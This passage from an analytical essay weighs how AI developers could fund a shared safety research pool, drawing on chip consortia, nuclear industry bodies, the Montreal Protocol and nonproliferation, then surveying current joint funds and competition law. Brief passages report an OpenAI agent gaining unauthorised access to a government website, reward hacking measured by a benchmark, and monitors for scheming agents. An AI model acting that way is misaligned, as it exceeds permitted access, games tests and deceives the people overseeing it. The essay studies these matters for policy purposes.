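Consortia probably benefit when members use similar technologies, because they can use more of one another's results. Selling in the same markets may hurt because each member's gain also strengthens its competitors. Basic research is further from any product, so members have less to lose by sharing it. AI developers use similar technology but also sell to the same customers, so a safety pool would have both the advantage and the drawback. On this evidence, it would do best with fundamental questions that don't yet affect anyone's products. The size of the budget made little measurable difference, though Branstetter and Sakakibara had only rough figures for what each company spent.

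Patent ownership rules may have encouraged members to hold back discoveries. Until 1990, the government assigned many patents from joint research to the consortium instead of the company that made the discovery. In a looser comparison than the one behind the 5% figure, members' lead in patents over outsiders shrank to about 14% in the eighth year after a consortium began, then jumped to about 86% in the ninth. Many consortia ended between the fourth and eighth years, and Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect that members waited until they could patent discoveries in their own names.

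There are more innocent explanations. Members may have needed a few years to build on what they had learned, and only the older consortia had reached a ninth year when the data ended. Still, a safety pool that claims ownership of every result or publishes it immediately gives members a reason to keep their most valuable ideas out of the joint project.

In 398 survey responses that Sakakibara collected, managers mostly mentioned benefits such as training researchers and didn't consider the consortia critical to their competitive position. Even these benefits may have depended partly on conditions in Japan. Researchers at large Japanese companies rarely changed employers, so consortia were one of the few ways for knowledge to move between firms. AI researchers change employers much more often and take their knowledge with them.

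### Nuclear plants that depended on one another

Owners of nuclear plants had more reason to worry about one another than chipmakers did, since a chipmaker could prosper while its rival failed. The cleanup after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania took 14 years and cost over $1 billion, according to *5 Lessons from the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident*, by the insurance broker Marsh. Marsh says the industry quickly realised that an accident at any plant would hurt every reactor owner. In 1979, the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to police safety at their own plants.

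INPO mainly helps plants apply good practice, so it is closer to the adoption side of a safety pool than to the research side. According to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, a team that includes staff from other plants spends two weeks at each site every two years and reports on its weaknesses. The plant's managers must reply in writing with their plans to fix them. An annual conference adds pressure from other utilities. INPO also collects operating data from around the world and passes on the lessons. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that the head of the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

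The plants pay for all this themselves and membership is voluntary, yet every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO. Fear of a shared disaster can't fully explain this, because each owner could still free-ride. Insurance gives each owner its own reason to join. Camacho reports that insurers use INPO's standards when they decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, goes further, claiming that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He also argues that a federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, had in effect made the plants insure one another. If he is right about insurance, membership is only formally voluntary.

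Members also benefit directly, because safer plants run more reliably. INPO puts the cost of recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown at about $10 million. Camacho cites MIT research from 1998 that credited INPO with fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output.

The United States has not had another nuclear accident like Three Mile Island, but it is hard to say how much of that is due to INPO. Every plant joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and the government also tightened its own standards, as the industry told the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee in 2009.

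INPO has found it harder to attract new companies. Of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors, only one has joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Another, Oklo, hopes to join, and Aalo Atomics says it is too early to commit. A company without a working reactor has no plant to insure and loses nothing from shutdowns, but its first accident could still damage the whole industry.

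As in the nuclear industry, a serious accident at one AI developer could turn the public and regulators against all of them. AI developers lack the nuclear industry's insurance arrangements, though the mutual insurer Trout proposes would provide something similar. They also compete more directly than the utilities that founded INPO, most of which had regional monopolies and could warn each other about a faulty valve without losing customers. An AI developer that reports a flaw in its model may lose business to the company it warns.

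### Utilities before and after deregulation

The utilities also had a research pool, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), founded in 1972 under pressure from Congress. According to an account published by the National Academies, members originally paid dues under a fixed formula based on their customers, power generation and revenue. The EPRI Journal (1985) reports 473 voluntary members, which delivered about 70% of the country's electricity.

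A regulated monopoly could fund shared research more easily because its regulator usually let it recover reasonable costs from customers, and it had few competitors that could benefit from the results. Deregulation weakened both advantages. The clearest evidence of the effect on voluntary funding comes from a smaller programme at MIT (1998), which had more than two dozen utilities and other organisations as members. Support for joint research shifted significantly once American legislators, particularly in California, introduced deregulation bills, apparently because utilities expected competition. Utilities also made deep cuts to their own research departments.

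EPRI survived and is still large. Its members now account for about 90% of American electric utility revenue, according to EnergyTech's *Electric Power Research Institute*, and ProPublica lists EPRI's 2024 revenue as $503 million. That revenue includes money from foreign members and other funders, so it doesn't show how much American utilities' dues fell after deregulation.

However, the way members pay has changed. EPRI's *PSC DR1 Request 34a Portfolio Pricing*, filed with Kentucky's utility regulator in 2025, prices research programmes separately. Joining a programme on advanced generation and carbon capture costs roughly $40,000, and supplementary projects cost extra. A utility can buy only the research it wants and leave others to fund the rest, so a high membership rate is a poor guide to how much each member contributes. All members still fund one common programme on emerging technologies,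 and EPRI makes many of its results free to the public.

AI developers are more like utilities after deregulation, since they compete for customers and can't count on a regulator to let them recover their dues. They might accept a similar arrangement, with a modest compulsory payment for research that everyone needs and separate charges for the rest. Research that helps every developer only a little would be hard to fund this way, because members choosing from a price list would leave it out.

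### What changes when firms choose to join

Companies that join a consortium are often stronger than those that don't, because governments want strong participants and strong companies can make better use of the results. Before SEMATECH existed, its future members were spending a larger share of their sales on research than other firms, so a simple comparison of members with non-members would overstate what the consortium achieved.

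Economists can reduce this problem by comparing each company with its own past, but a company's plans may change just as it joins. A company that has decided to move into a new technology has a reason both to join a consortium and to file more patents. There is some sign of this in the Japanese data. In the looser comparison, members were already about 63% ahead of outsiders in the year their consortium began, even after allowing for their earlier patents, and joint research could hardly have produced results that quickly. Branstetter and Sakakibara also learned from interviews that companies often ran their own parallel projects when a technology looked promising. They couldn't measure that spending, so even the 5% gain may partly reflect work outside the consortium.

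Irwin and Klenow looked for a variable that would predict membership without depending on a company's research plans. They tried company size, but it predicted membership too weakly to be useful. Their explanation of SEMATECH's savings also implies that members and outsiders differed. If every company could have saved as much by joining, all but the smallest should have wanted to join, so those that stayed out probably expected to gain less.

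The AI developers that join a pool first are likely to be those that gain most from it, so their results will overstate what the pool offers the rest. To bring in every developer, a membership threshold or side payment has to be enough to attract those with the least to gain, and voluntary consortia provide almost no evidence about such companies.

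## How states have paid for and transferred safety technology

Treaties sometimes bring in parties that expect to gain little, which research consortia seldom tried to do. The best-known example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, an agreement to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. It now has 198 parties, practically every government in the world. The Protocol combines a membership threshold, penalties on outsiders, payments to poorer members and technology transfer. That combination makes it very relevant to a safety pool, but it is hard to tell which inducement worked.

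### The Montreal Protocol's threshold and trade bans

The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after at least 11 parties had ratified it and those parties accounted for at least two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals it controlled. It met both conditions in time to start on 1 January 1989. Neither eleven small countries nor a few large consumers could have brought it into force alone. Because the rule used 1986 figures, no party's share could change while the others were deciding. AI developers could use the same rule, measuring shares of computing power instead of CFC consumption.

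Article 4 of the 1987 Montreal Protocol required members to stop importing the main CFCs from non-members in 1990 and to stop exporting them to non-members in 1993. Members later banned imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. They decided it was impractical to extend this ban to goods made using CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with the chemicals. A non-member was exempt from the bans if it showed that it met the protocol's limits.

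Developing countries with low consumption had ten more years to comply. During that time, they could buy the chemicals from rich member countries. Producers there could exceed their own limits to supply them, typically by 10% or 15% of their earlier output. A developing country outside the treaty lost access to those suppliers, so joining was the safer choice even for a country that wanted to keep using CFCs for a while.

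Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the trade restrictions turned a free-riding problem into a coordination problem. Each country that joined cut off more of an outsider's trade, until joining became the better choice even for a country that cared little about ozone. In the running example, suppose each member's refusal to trade lowers an outsider's payoff by 0.18 and leaves the member's own payoff unchanged.

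| Members so far | Outsider's gain without a trade ban | Outsider's gain with a trade ban | Its gain if it joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.66 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.88 | 1.0 |

An outsider still does slightly better by staying out when the pool has three members, but does better by joining when it has four. Once all the developers have joined, none gains by leaving. A threshold of four therefore gets them past the point where they might otherwise stop joining. Unlike the threshold of five without a trade ban, it doesn't depend on a threat to abandon the pool. A developer that refuses to join can get at most 0.88, compared with 1.0 when everyone joins.

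The members must still be willing to enforce the trade ban. Barrett argues that they were willing because the ban kept CFC production from moving to countries outside the treaty. Such a move would have taken business from the members' companies and undone some of the environmental benefit. AI developers would probably need governments to impose a similar ban, and a government might be reluctant to cut off a rival whose models its own companies use.

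### Paying for the added cost

Trade bans did less to persuade China and India, which had large domestic markets and little reason to pay for a problem that richer countries had mostly caused. In 1990, the members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund to pay for developing countries' transition. The UN Environment Programme's *Draft Decisions on the Financial Mechanism* (1990) proposed that the fund cover "all agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of complying with the treaty. The members budgeted $160 million for 1991–1993 and offered up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

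If a refrigerator factory spends $1 million on equipment that doesn't need CFCs and then saves $200,000 on materials, its incremental cost is $800,000. The rules published by the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, require such savings to be taken into account and warn against counting a cost twice. The rules also describe the payments as an incentive for early adoption.

Under this rule, a fund can pay a member more than is needed to persuade it. In the running example, any payment above 0.6 would persuade a developer to apply a safety method. A fund that covered incremental costs would pay the full cost of 1, because it wouldn't deduct the 0.4 that the developer gains from greater safety. But accountants can check what equipment costs, whereas a developer could easily understate how much it values safety. Paying the extra 0.4 may be reasonable to avoid a dispute over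 that value.

Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 10*, the treaty's text on finance, richer members contribute according to the scale the United Nations uses for its own dues, and their payments must be in addition to other aid. If members vote on the Fund, a proposal needs a two-thirds majority that includes most of the contributing countries and most of the recipients, so neither group can outvote the other. A safety pool with a few large funders and many small users might need a similar rule.

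Unlike a pool of identical developers, the Fund could rely on payments because rich countries gained far more from protecting the ozone layer than they paid, and they would have lost trade by leaving the treaty. The closest equivalent among AI developers would be a large company that paid smaller ones to adopt safety methods because an accident at any of them would damage its business.

The Multilateral Fund's adopted budgets for 1991–2026 total about $6.2 billion, according to its published figures. This total overstates what countries contributed, because some budgets included money left over from earlier periods. From 1994 to 2023, each three-year budget was between $450 million and $573 million. The budget then rose to $965 million for 2024–2026, as countries began to phase down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), greenhouse gases that had replaced many CFCs.

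That increase didn't last. The Ozone Secretariat reported that in November 2026 members agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, of which only $360 million was new money. According to UNEP, the treaty's expert panel had estimated the need at $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion. The remaining $335 million in the budget was carried over, which suggests that slow spending explains some of the gap. Still, contributors who promise to pay all agreed costs can limit the costs they agree to, and a safety pool whose members renegotiated its budget every three years would have the same weakness.

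### Who shared the substitutes

The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 10A* requires members to take "every practicable step" to quickly transfer the best available substitutes to developing countries on "fair and most favourable conditions". This obligation binds governments, but private companies owned much of the technology.

Companies that merely used CFCs were often willing to share what they knew. Electronics makers had used the chemicals to clean circuit boards, and a better cleaning method gave them little advantage in selling telephones or computers. *Methodological and Technological issues in Technology Transfer*, a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, describes a conference, with a trade fair alongside, where companies exchanged methods freely, much as scientists do. The Multilateral Fund supported this work by paying for projects ranging from national plans to individual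 installations.

Chemical companies that sold the substitutes had much more to lose. Indian producers that wanted to make HFC-134a, a replacement for the CFC in refrigerators, had trouble getting a licence on acceptable terms. An AI developer may resemble either kind of company. It can share a procedure for reporting accidents without giving up anything it sells, but a method that makes its model more reliable may be one reason customers choose that model.

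### Did cheap substitutes do the work?

The rival explanation for the Protocol's near-universal membership is that complying turned out to be cheap. Barrett cites a 1988 estimate by the US Environmental Protection Agency that the treaty would bring the United States about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing skin cancer deaths, at a cost of $21 billion. Even acting alone, the country would have received about $1.4 trillion in benefits for the same cost. In Olson's terms, the world was a privileged group, with at least one member ready to act whatever the others did.

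Murdoch and Sandler (1997), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, studied cuts in CFC emissions during the late 1980s, before the Montreal Protocol required any. They concluded that the cuts were consistent with each country acting in its own interest. Substitutes also cost much less than many had predicted. On this view, the treaty mostly required cuts that countries would have made anyway.

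But cheap substitutes resulted partly from the treaty. *Methodological and Technological issues in Technology Transfer* points out that countries agreed to the first cuts before adequate substitutes were on the market. Chemical companies had little reason to develop a more expensive alternative until they expected governments to restrict the cheap one. The early cuts could also have been a response to the coming treaty, since companies knew governments were negotiating it.

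The two explanations probably apply to different countries. Self-interest seems enough to explain why the United States acted, while the trade bans and payments better explain why countries with less to gain joined. China and India joined after members offered them money, which fits Barrett's account, though substitutes were also getting cheaper at the time.

The Kigali Amendment of 2016 extended the Protocol to HFCs. allAfrica's *Rwanda: Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%* reports that 176 of the 198 parties have ratified it, although its ban on trade with non-members doesn't start until 2033. Countries may have joined because they expected the ban, or because they already belonged to a treaty that paid for compliance. HFCs solved the ozone problem but turned out to be a serious climate problem, and a safety method could likewise solve one problem and create another.

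The Protocol is comparable to the part of a safety pool in which everyone must adopt a known method. It is a much weaker guide to paying for research that might fail, or to cooperation among a few close rivals. It also covers physical goods that customs officers can inspect, but smugglers still brought large amounts of the banned chemicals into the United States and the European Union. Scientists can partly check countries' reports by measuring gases in the air, and they have found more HFC-23, a particularly potent HFC, than those reports can explain. There is no comparable way for outsiders to measure whether an AI developer has applied a safety method.

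### Nuclear power in return for restraint

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is the main real-world example of the exchange of technology for restraint that Stafford and Trager modelled. Members that renounce nuclear weapons in return for civilian help must also accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. To take effect, the treaty needed ratification by three named states, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, plus 40 others.

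Nuclear suppliers helped recipients build power stations but tried not to share weapons technology, whereas the leader in Stafford and Trager's model shares the contested technology itself. Civilian and weapons technology are difficult to separate. A plant that enriches uranium for reactor fuel can also enrich it for a bomb, and reprocessing used fuel yields plutonium, which can also be used in a bomb.

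Suppliers therefore attach conditions. New Paradigms Forum's *A New Approach to Civil Nuclear Cooperation Policy* explains that American supply agreements require inspections, physical protection of nuclear material and peaceful use. Recipients can't enrich, reprocess or pass on American-supplied material without consent. American negotiators also try to get them to buy fuel on the open market instead of learning to make it.

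India is the classic example of a country misusing civilian nuclear help. It made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. India received this help before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty existed and never joined it, so the case shows the danger of civilian help but is a weaker test of the treaty's rules.

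*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. It found that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to build a bomb, especially if they faced military threats. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow, 2014) found a similar pattern for International Atomic Energy Agency aid related to nuclear fuel. Civilian projects train engineers, which may make a weapons programme more tempting to a government.

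Other evidence suggests that civilian nuclear help can restrain a recipient from seeking nuclear weapons. In the mid-1970s, South Korea gave up a plan to buy a French reprocessing plant after the United States threatened its reactor financing. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) finds that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. Miller argues that such programmes attract scrutiny, and that dependence on foreign suppliers makes sanctions more painful. *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (Fuhrmann and Lupu, 2016) finds that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to pursue weapons, even after allowing for differences between countries that join and those that don't.

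These findings are less contradictory than they look, because the type of help matters. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) finds that help with enrichment, reprocessing or weapon design makes a country more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. A supplier of reactor fuel keeps some influence over the country receiving it, but a supplier that teaches engineers to enrich uranium can't take that knowledge back.

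None of this evidence is conclusive. Only ten countries have built nuclear weapons, so a few cases have a large effect on the statistics. Some governments may have sought civilian help because they secretly wanted a bomb. Joining the treaty may also have been easy for governments that didn't want one. Many treaty members had American or Soviet protection, which was probably worth more to them than civilian nuclear help.

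For AI developers, giving a rival access to a model or computing power that has to be renewed is more like supplying reactor fuel, while training the rival's staff is more like teaching enrichment. The comparison helps decide what a pool should give a member whose intentions are in doubt. It helps less with enforcement, because inspectors can weigh uranium but can't easily tell whether someone has copied a model's files. Most safety pools would also ask members for money or research, which is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a weapon.

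### When nuclear powers made their enemies safer

A nuclear power has reason to want even its enemies' weapons to be secure, since an accidental launch could start a war. In *Keep your enemies safer*, Ding (2024) asks why the United States shared technology for securing weapons in some cases and withheld it in others. An important example is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from using a nuclear weapon without the right code.

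| Recipient | Period | Technology | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–1963 | Basic | Shared |
| China | 1990–1999 | Complex | Withheld |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex | Withheld |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex | Shared |

Ding's explanation depends on how much sensitive detail a technology reveals and how much tacit knowledge its transfer requires. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people learn by working together and can't fully write down. The idea of a basic lock required little tacit knowledge and revealed almost nothing about the warhead. American officials could explain it in conversation, and one described it in a public speech in December 1962. Soviet engineers could then design their own locks.

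A complex lock is part of the weapon and has to disable the warhead if a thief tries to bypass it, so engineers can't fit one without understanding how the warhead works. Written instructions are not enough, so the two teams have to work together, but the more closely they do, the more likely someone is to reveal a secret. Ding argues that scientists can manage this risk only if they have built up trust through earlier cooperation. They then know what they can discuss and can explain a principle without giving away a design.

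American and Russian weapons scientists built that trust through exchanges between their laboratories after the Cold War. The United States and China had less of it. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes China as an eager latecomer to nuclear cooperation with the United States, which was then far ahead. Their laboratories began to work together in the 1990s, but the contacts collapsed in 1999 amid American accusations of nuclear espionage. Distrust between the United States and Pakistan was mutual, and Pakistani officials feared that an American lock might contain a hidden switch to disable their weapons. The United States instead provided less sensitive help, such as equipment and training for guarding nuclear sites.

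The Soviet case is the best evidence that the technology itself affects whether states share it. The United States shared the basic lock with the Soviet Union in 1962 but withheld complex technology from China in the 1990s, even though the Soviet Union had been a far more dangerous enemy. The basic lock both needed less tacit knowledge and revealed less, so the comparison can't show which of these features mattered.

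Politics could explain much of the rest. Russia in the 1990s was friendly, short of money and had thousands of poorly guarded weapons, which gave the United States an unusually strong motive to help. China faced accusations of spying, and Pakistan had built its weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Ding has only four cases, all with the same supplier, so he can show that his explanation is plausible but not how much it adds to the political ones.

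Trust can also disappear after governments have invested in it. China and the United States opened a joint training centre for nuclear security outside Beijing in 2016, but strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks. In July 2026, NTI and two Chinese organisations held unofficial talks at the centre to keep experts in contact.

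AI safety methods differ in the same two ways. A developer can describe a test for deception in a paper, and its rivals can build their own version. Helping a rival change its training process is harder, since engineers from each company may learn how the other builds its models. Ding's findings suggest starting staff exchanges on harmless subjects long before anyone needs help with a sensitive one. AI developers have an advantage because their researchers often change employers and already know people at rival companies. But AI developers also compete for customers, so making a rival's models safer could cost them sales, which wasn't a concern when American scientists made Soviet weapons safer.

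### Fixed shares at CERN and ITER

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, charges its member states according to national income. Richer countries pay more for the same right to take part, and members don't have to bargain over who gains most from each experiment. A shared pool of AI safety research could charge developers according to revenue, as SEMATECH charged its members according to semiconductor sales. However, it would then charge little to a company that had raised a lot of money and trained a powerful model but sold almost nothing.

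ITER, an international project to build an experimental fusion reactor in France, has fixed shares too. The European Union, as host, is responsible for five elevenths of the construction cost, and China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are responsible for one eleventh each. Members deliver most of their share as components instead of cash, because each wants its own companies to learn how to make them.

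This arrangement encourages states to join the project but slows its completion. ITER's organisers originally expected to switch the reactor on in 2016. In 2024, they proposed starting research in 2034, at an additional cost of about €5 billion. The pandemic, defective components and large parts that didn't fit together properly all contributed to the delays. When every member builds a different part, one late delivery can hold up the others, so even a project meant to produce new knowledge can become a weakest-link problem.

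A country may fail to pay its share even when that share is fixed. In 2008, the US Congress provided only about $11 million of the roughly $160 million planned for ITER. The other partners could hardly expel the United States, because it was supposed to supply essential components.

CERN and ITER are useful precedents for the part of a safety pool that funds research too expensive for one party. They are a poor guide to research that members could use to compete with one another within a year, because particle physics has few immediate commercial uses and fusion power is still far from being a product. A safety method for today's AI models could also be obsolete within two years, whereas ITER's reactor may still be useful if it starts 18 years late. A safety pool should therefore collect most of its dues in cash and ask for contributions in kind only when money can't buy what it needs, such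 as access to an unreleased model.

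## What AI developers have pooled since 2023

AI developers have pooled far less money for research than chipmakers did. SEMATECH spent about $200 million a year, while the AI Safety Fund, developers' main joint research fund, has raised more than $10 million in total since 2023. Developers also contribute tests, software, warnings about flaws and published papers, which are harder to value and may well be worth more than the money.

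### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 as an industry body for developers of frontier models, the most capable models of the day. According to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page, the fund was supported by these four companies, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The page does not give the amounts, so the developers' share could be large or small.

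The Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, ran the fund at first. It announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the fund directly since then, so the developers' own industry body now oversees grants for independent tests of the developers' models.

The fund has made two rounds of grants. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from December 2025, names 11 recipients that received more than $5 million in total, an average of over $450,000 each. The Forum chose them from over 100 proposals and rejected about nine in ten. Many of the rejected proposals may have been weak, but researchers could probably have used more money. The fund had invited proposals in late 2024, about a year before the announcement. Some recipients may have had their money sooner, but a year's delay can make a test out of date before anyone runs it, because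 new models come out so quickly.

Judging by their titles, most of the 11 projects concern tests for dangerous abilities or ways to detect misuse or monitor AI agents. Apollo Research, for example, is building monitors for scheming, in which an AI agent secretly works against the people it is supposed to serve. None of the projects appears to be a new method for training safer models. This fits Blomquist and colleagues' argument that developers can cooperate most easily on work that doesn't also improve capabilities. It may also reflect what outside researchers can do without access to unreleased models.

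The Forum plans to spend the "remaining funds" on narrowly defined projects that tackle urgent obstacles. The phrase suggests that the Forum collected the money once, whereas SEMATECH charged yearly dues. If so, contributors have no later payment to withhold when one of them stops giving, so they can't use the conditional cooperation that groups in laboratory experiments rely on.

### A larger fund run by a government

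The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests the most powerful models before their release, runs a bigger fund called the Alignment Project. By February 2026, the fund had over £27 million for about 60 projects. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth, and the rest came from the British government, other companies and charities. The Institute planned a second round.

OpenAI's gift was worth about $7.5 million, or about 0.04% of its 2025 annualized revenue of over $20 billion. At SEMATECH's rate of 1% of sales, with no maximum, OpenAI would have owed over $200 million.

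The 0.04% is a better measure of how much OpenAI will pay for safety research that it doesn't control than of how much it spends on safety overall, because it excludes the company's in-house work, including research that it publishes. Even as a measure of outside funding, it covers only one gift to one fund.

In the running example, contributing became worthwhile for a developer once an outside funder added more than 1.5 for every 1 the developer spent. The Alignment Project's other backers put in almost 4 for every 1 from OpenAI. That would be more than enough to make contributing worthwhile if their money had depended on OpenAI's, but there is no sign that it did. OpenAI may have had other reasons to give, such as its reputation or influence over a field it recruits from.

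Taxpayers may soon pay a larger share. In October 2026 the British government announced an extra £120 million for the Institute, more than four times the Alignment Project's total in February, according to the Straits Times article *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The government hasn't said how much of the money will go to outside researchers. If developers treat public money as a substitute for their own, as contributors do in Bergstrom, Blume and Varian's model, some of the increase will replace gifts like OpenAI's.

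The Institute also needs access to models, which governments can disrupt, and British funding can't guarantee access to American ones. At the start of October 2026, the commentator thezvi reported in *AI #188* that the White House was cutting the Institute off. Two weeks later, *AI #190* reported that the Institute had regained access.

### Warnings that only members receive

The Forum now has six members, the four founders plus Amazon and Meta, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), a paper on competition law. At launch, the founders opened membership to organisations that develop frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and are willing to support the Forum's joint work. The Forum doesn't appear to publish its dues. Amazon and Meta are not among the AI Safety Fund's listed contributors, though their payments to the Forum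 may help cover the fund's running costs.

Admitting only developers of frontier models keeps out small companies that would contribute almost nothing to the Forum. But a company about to build its first dangerous model may not qualify until it has built it, and a developer with a poor safety record may not qualify at all, even though these companies would benefit most from other developers' warnings.

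Members have been able to exchange such warnings under an agreement they signed in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page lists three kinds of information that the agreement covers:

- vulnerabilities, such as a jailbreak or a way to corrupt a model's training data
- threats, such as signs that somebody is trying to steal or manipulate a model
- capabilities of concern, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, or a model's ability to act on its own

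The Forum's exchange is the closest thing developers have to a members-only benefit, and it costs little to provide. The agreement is voluntary. Felstead noted in November 2025 that the Forum had published very few details of how it works. The Forum has since issued a progress update in February 2026 and a paper on incident reporting in May.

A member that reports a flaw in its product reveals a weakness to its competitors. It has a reason to do so if it expects equally useful reports in return, but members can't easily tell when one of them is holding something back, and outsiders know even less. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's news summary, reports that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government website for health statistics in June 2026. The public learned of it in September, from Australia's prime minister. Nobody outside the Forum can say whether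 OpenAI had told the other members before then.

A newer promise to share warnings, the "Paris call for AI safety and security", is open to more companies. Ten AI companies and six governments signed it, agreeing to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when something goes wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere among the signatories. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments have not signed, and it is unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

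### Tests, tools and papers

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each contributed staff time and internal safety tests to evaluate the other's models, and both published what they found. Felstead points out that they tested only models already on the market. A test before release would be more useful because the developer could still fix the problem, but it would also show a competitor what the developer was about to release. Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, nevertheless proposed in September 2026 that competing companies test one another's models before release.

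Developers also give away software. Anthropic, for example, released the testing program Petri and the code from the experiment by Chen and colleagues.

Some tools come from companies that don't train frontier models. Gray Swan (2026), a security company, launched a public tracker in December that scores leading models on 17 safety benchmarks, 12 of which the company developed with the chipmaker Nvidia. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. In initial results, five models from Anthropic and OpenAI had rates between 0.7% and 9.5%, the lowest of any Gray Swan tested. Anyone may reuse the results if they credit the source.

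Gray Swan pays for the tracker and sells private tests to AI developers, so the free results help advertise its business. This can fund a public good even if none of its users contribute. The tracker may also make customers more willing to pay for safety, since the travel agency in Tsoy's example can reward a safer model only if it can tell which model is safer. Gray Swan says much of the developers' own test data remains private. The company has a commercial reason to emphasise this, but few outsiders would dispute it.

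Published papers are probably the largest contribution, and the easiest for a developer to cut back. In 2025, Google DeepMind reportedly introduced a six-month delay for some generative AI papers that it considered strategically important. The delay was meant to protect its competitive position, so it mainly affects work on capabilities. But a safety method that also makes a model more useful could easily count as strategic. If results stay useful for two years, a six-month delay withholds a quarter of their value from outsiders. That loss would slow everyone else's safety work, but it isn't enough to hold a full pool together in the running example.

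### Who pays and who only uses the results

The table shows which developers take part in four joint arrangements. The last two columns cover a standards body that three companies are planning and a voluntary accord that developers signed at the White House in September 2026.

| Developer | Listed as a contributor to the AI Safety Fund | Forum member | Planning the standards body | Signed the White House accord |
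|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | No | Yes | No | No |
| xAI | No | No | No | Yes |

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI appear in every column, but this is weak evidence that they form the stable pool of three from the running example, with other developers free-riding on them. The sums are so small that no developer would notice the cost of joining, so free-riding is a poor explanation for staying out. Distrust of the founders, a different view of the risks or lack of interest could explain it just as well.

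Lack of money doesn't explain the small sums either. Thezvi's newsletter puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. At that rate, the company takes in $10 million, roughly the whole AI Safety Fund, in about 80 minutes. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that Anthropic's stock market listing in November was worth $81.3 billion.

Any developer can use the published results, including those that have never contributed to a joint fund. Some of these non-contributors publish safety research of their own, so they aren't necessarily free-riders. Use of the results is hard to track because it leaves no public trace. A company can apply a paper's method to its next model without mentioning it, or praise the paper without using the method.

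Developers also don't report their safety spending in a form that outsiders can compare, and much of their research serves both safety and capability. As a listed company, Anthropic now has to publish accounts, but they don't have to separate safety from other research. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a gift to a joint fund adds to a developer's safety spending or replaces part of it. Without separate figures for safety spending, researchers can't measure for AI either the crowding-out that theory predicts or the savings that Irwin and Klenow estimated for SEMATECH.

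### What competition law allows

Developers often cite competition law as a reason not to cooperate more. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts treat some agreements as illegal per se, whatever their justification. They judge most others under the rule of reason, asking whether the agreement helps competition more than it harms it.

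The table applies these rules to agreements that developers might make, following Felstead's analysis.

| What developers agree to do | Likely treatment under American law |
|---|---|
| Design and run safety tests together under a contract | Rule of reason |
| Tell one another about flaws and accidents | Probably lawful if they leave out prices and release plans |
| Set a minimum price so that everyone can afford safety work | Illegal per se |
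| Divide up customers or products to avoid duplicating effort | Illegal per se |
| Pause development together if a model fails a test | Could well be illegal per se |
| Pause whenever a shared auditor reports a failure at any of them | Risky, with some argument for the rule of reason |
| Pause because a law requires it | Lawful |

A research pool is much safer legally than an agreement to slow down. Its main protection is the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, passed in 1984 and renamed in 1993, which requires courts to judge joint research contracts under the rule of reason. The Act also limits the damages members might owe if they notify the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). A plaintiff who proves $100 million of harm in an antitrust case can normally collect $300 million, but only $100 million from a pool that has given notice. A pool that wins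 its case may be able to recover its legal fees.

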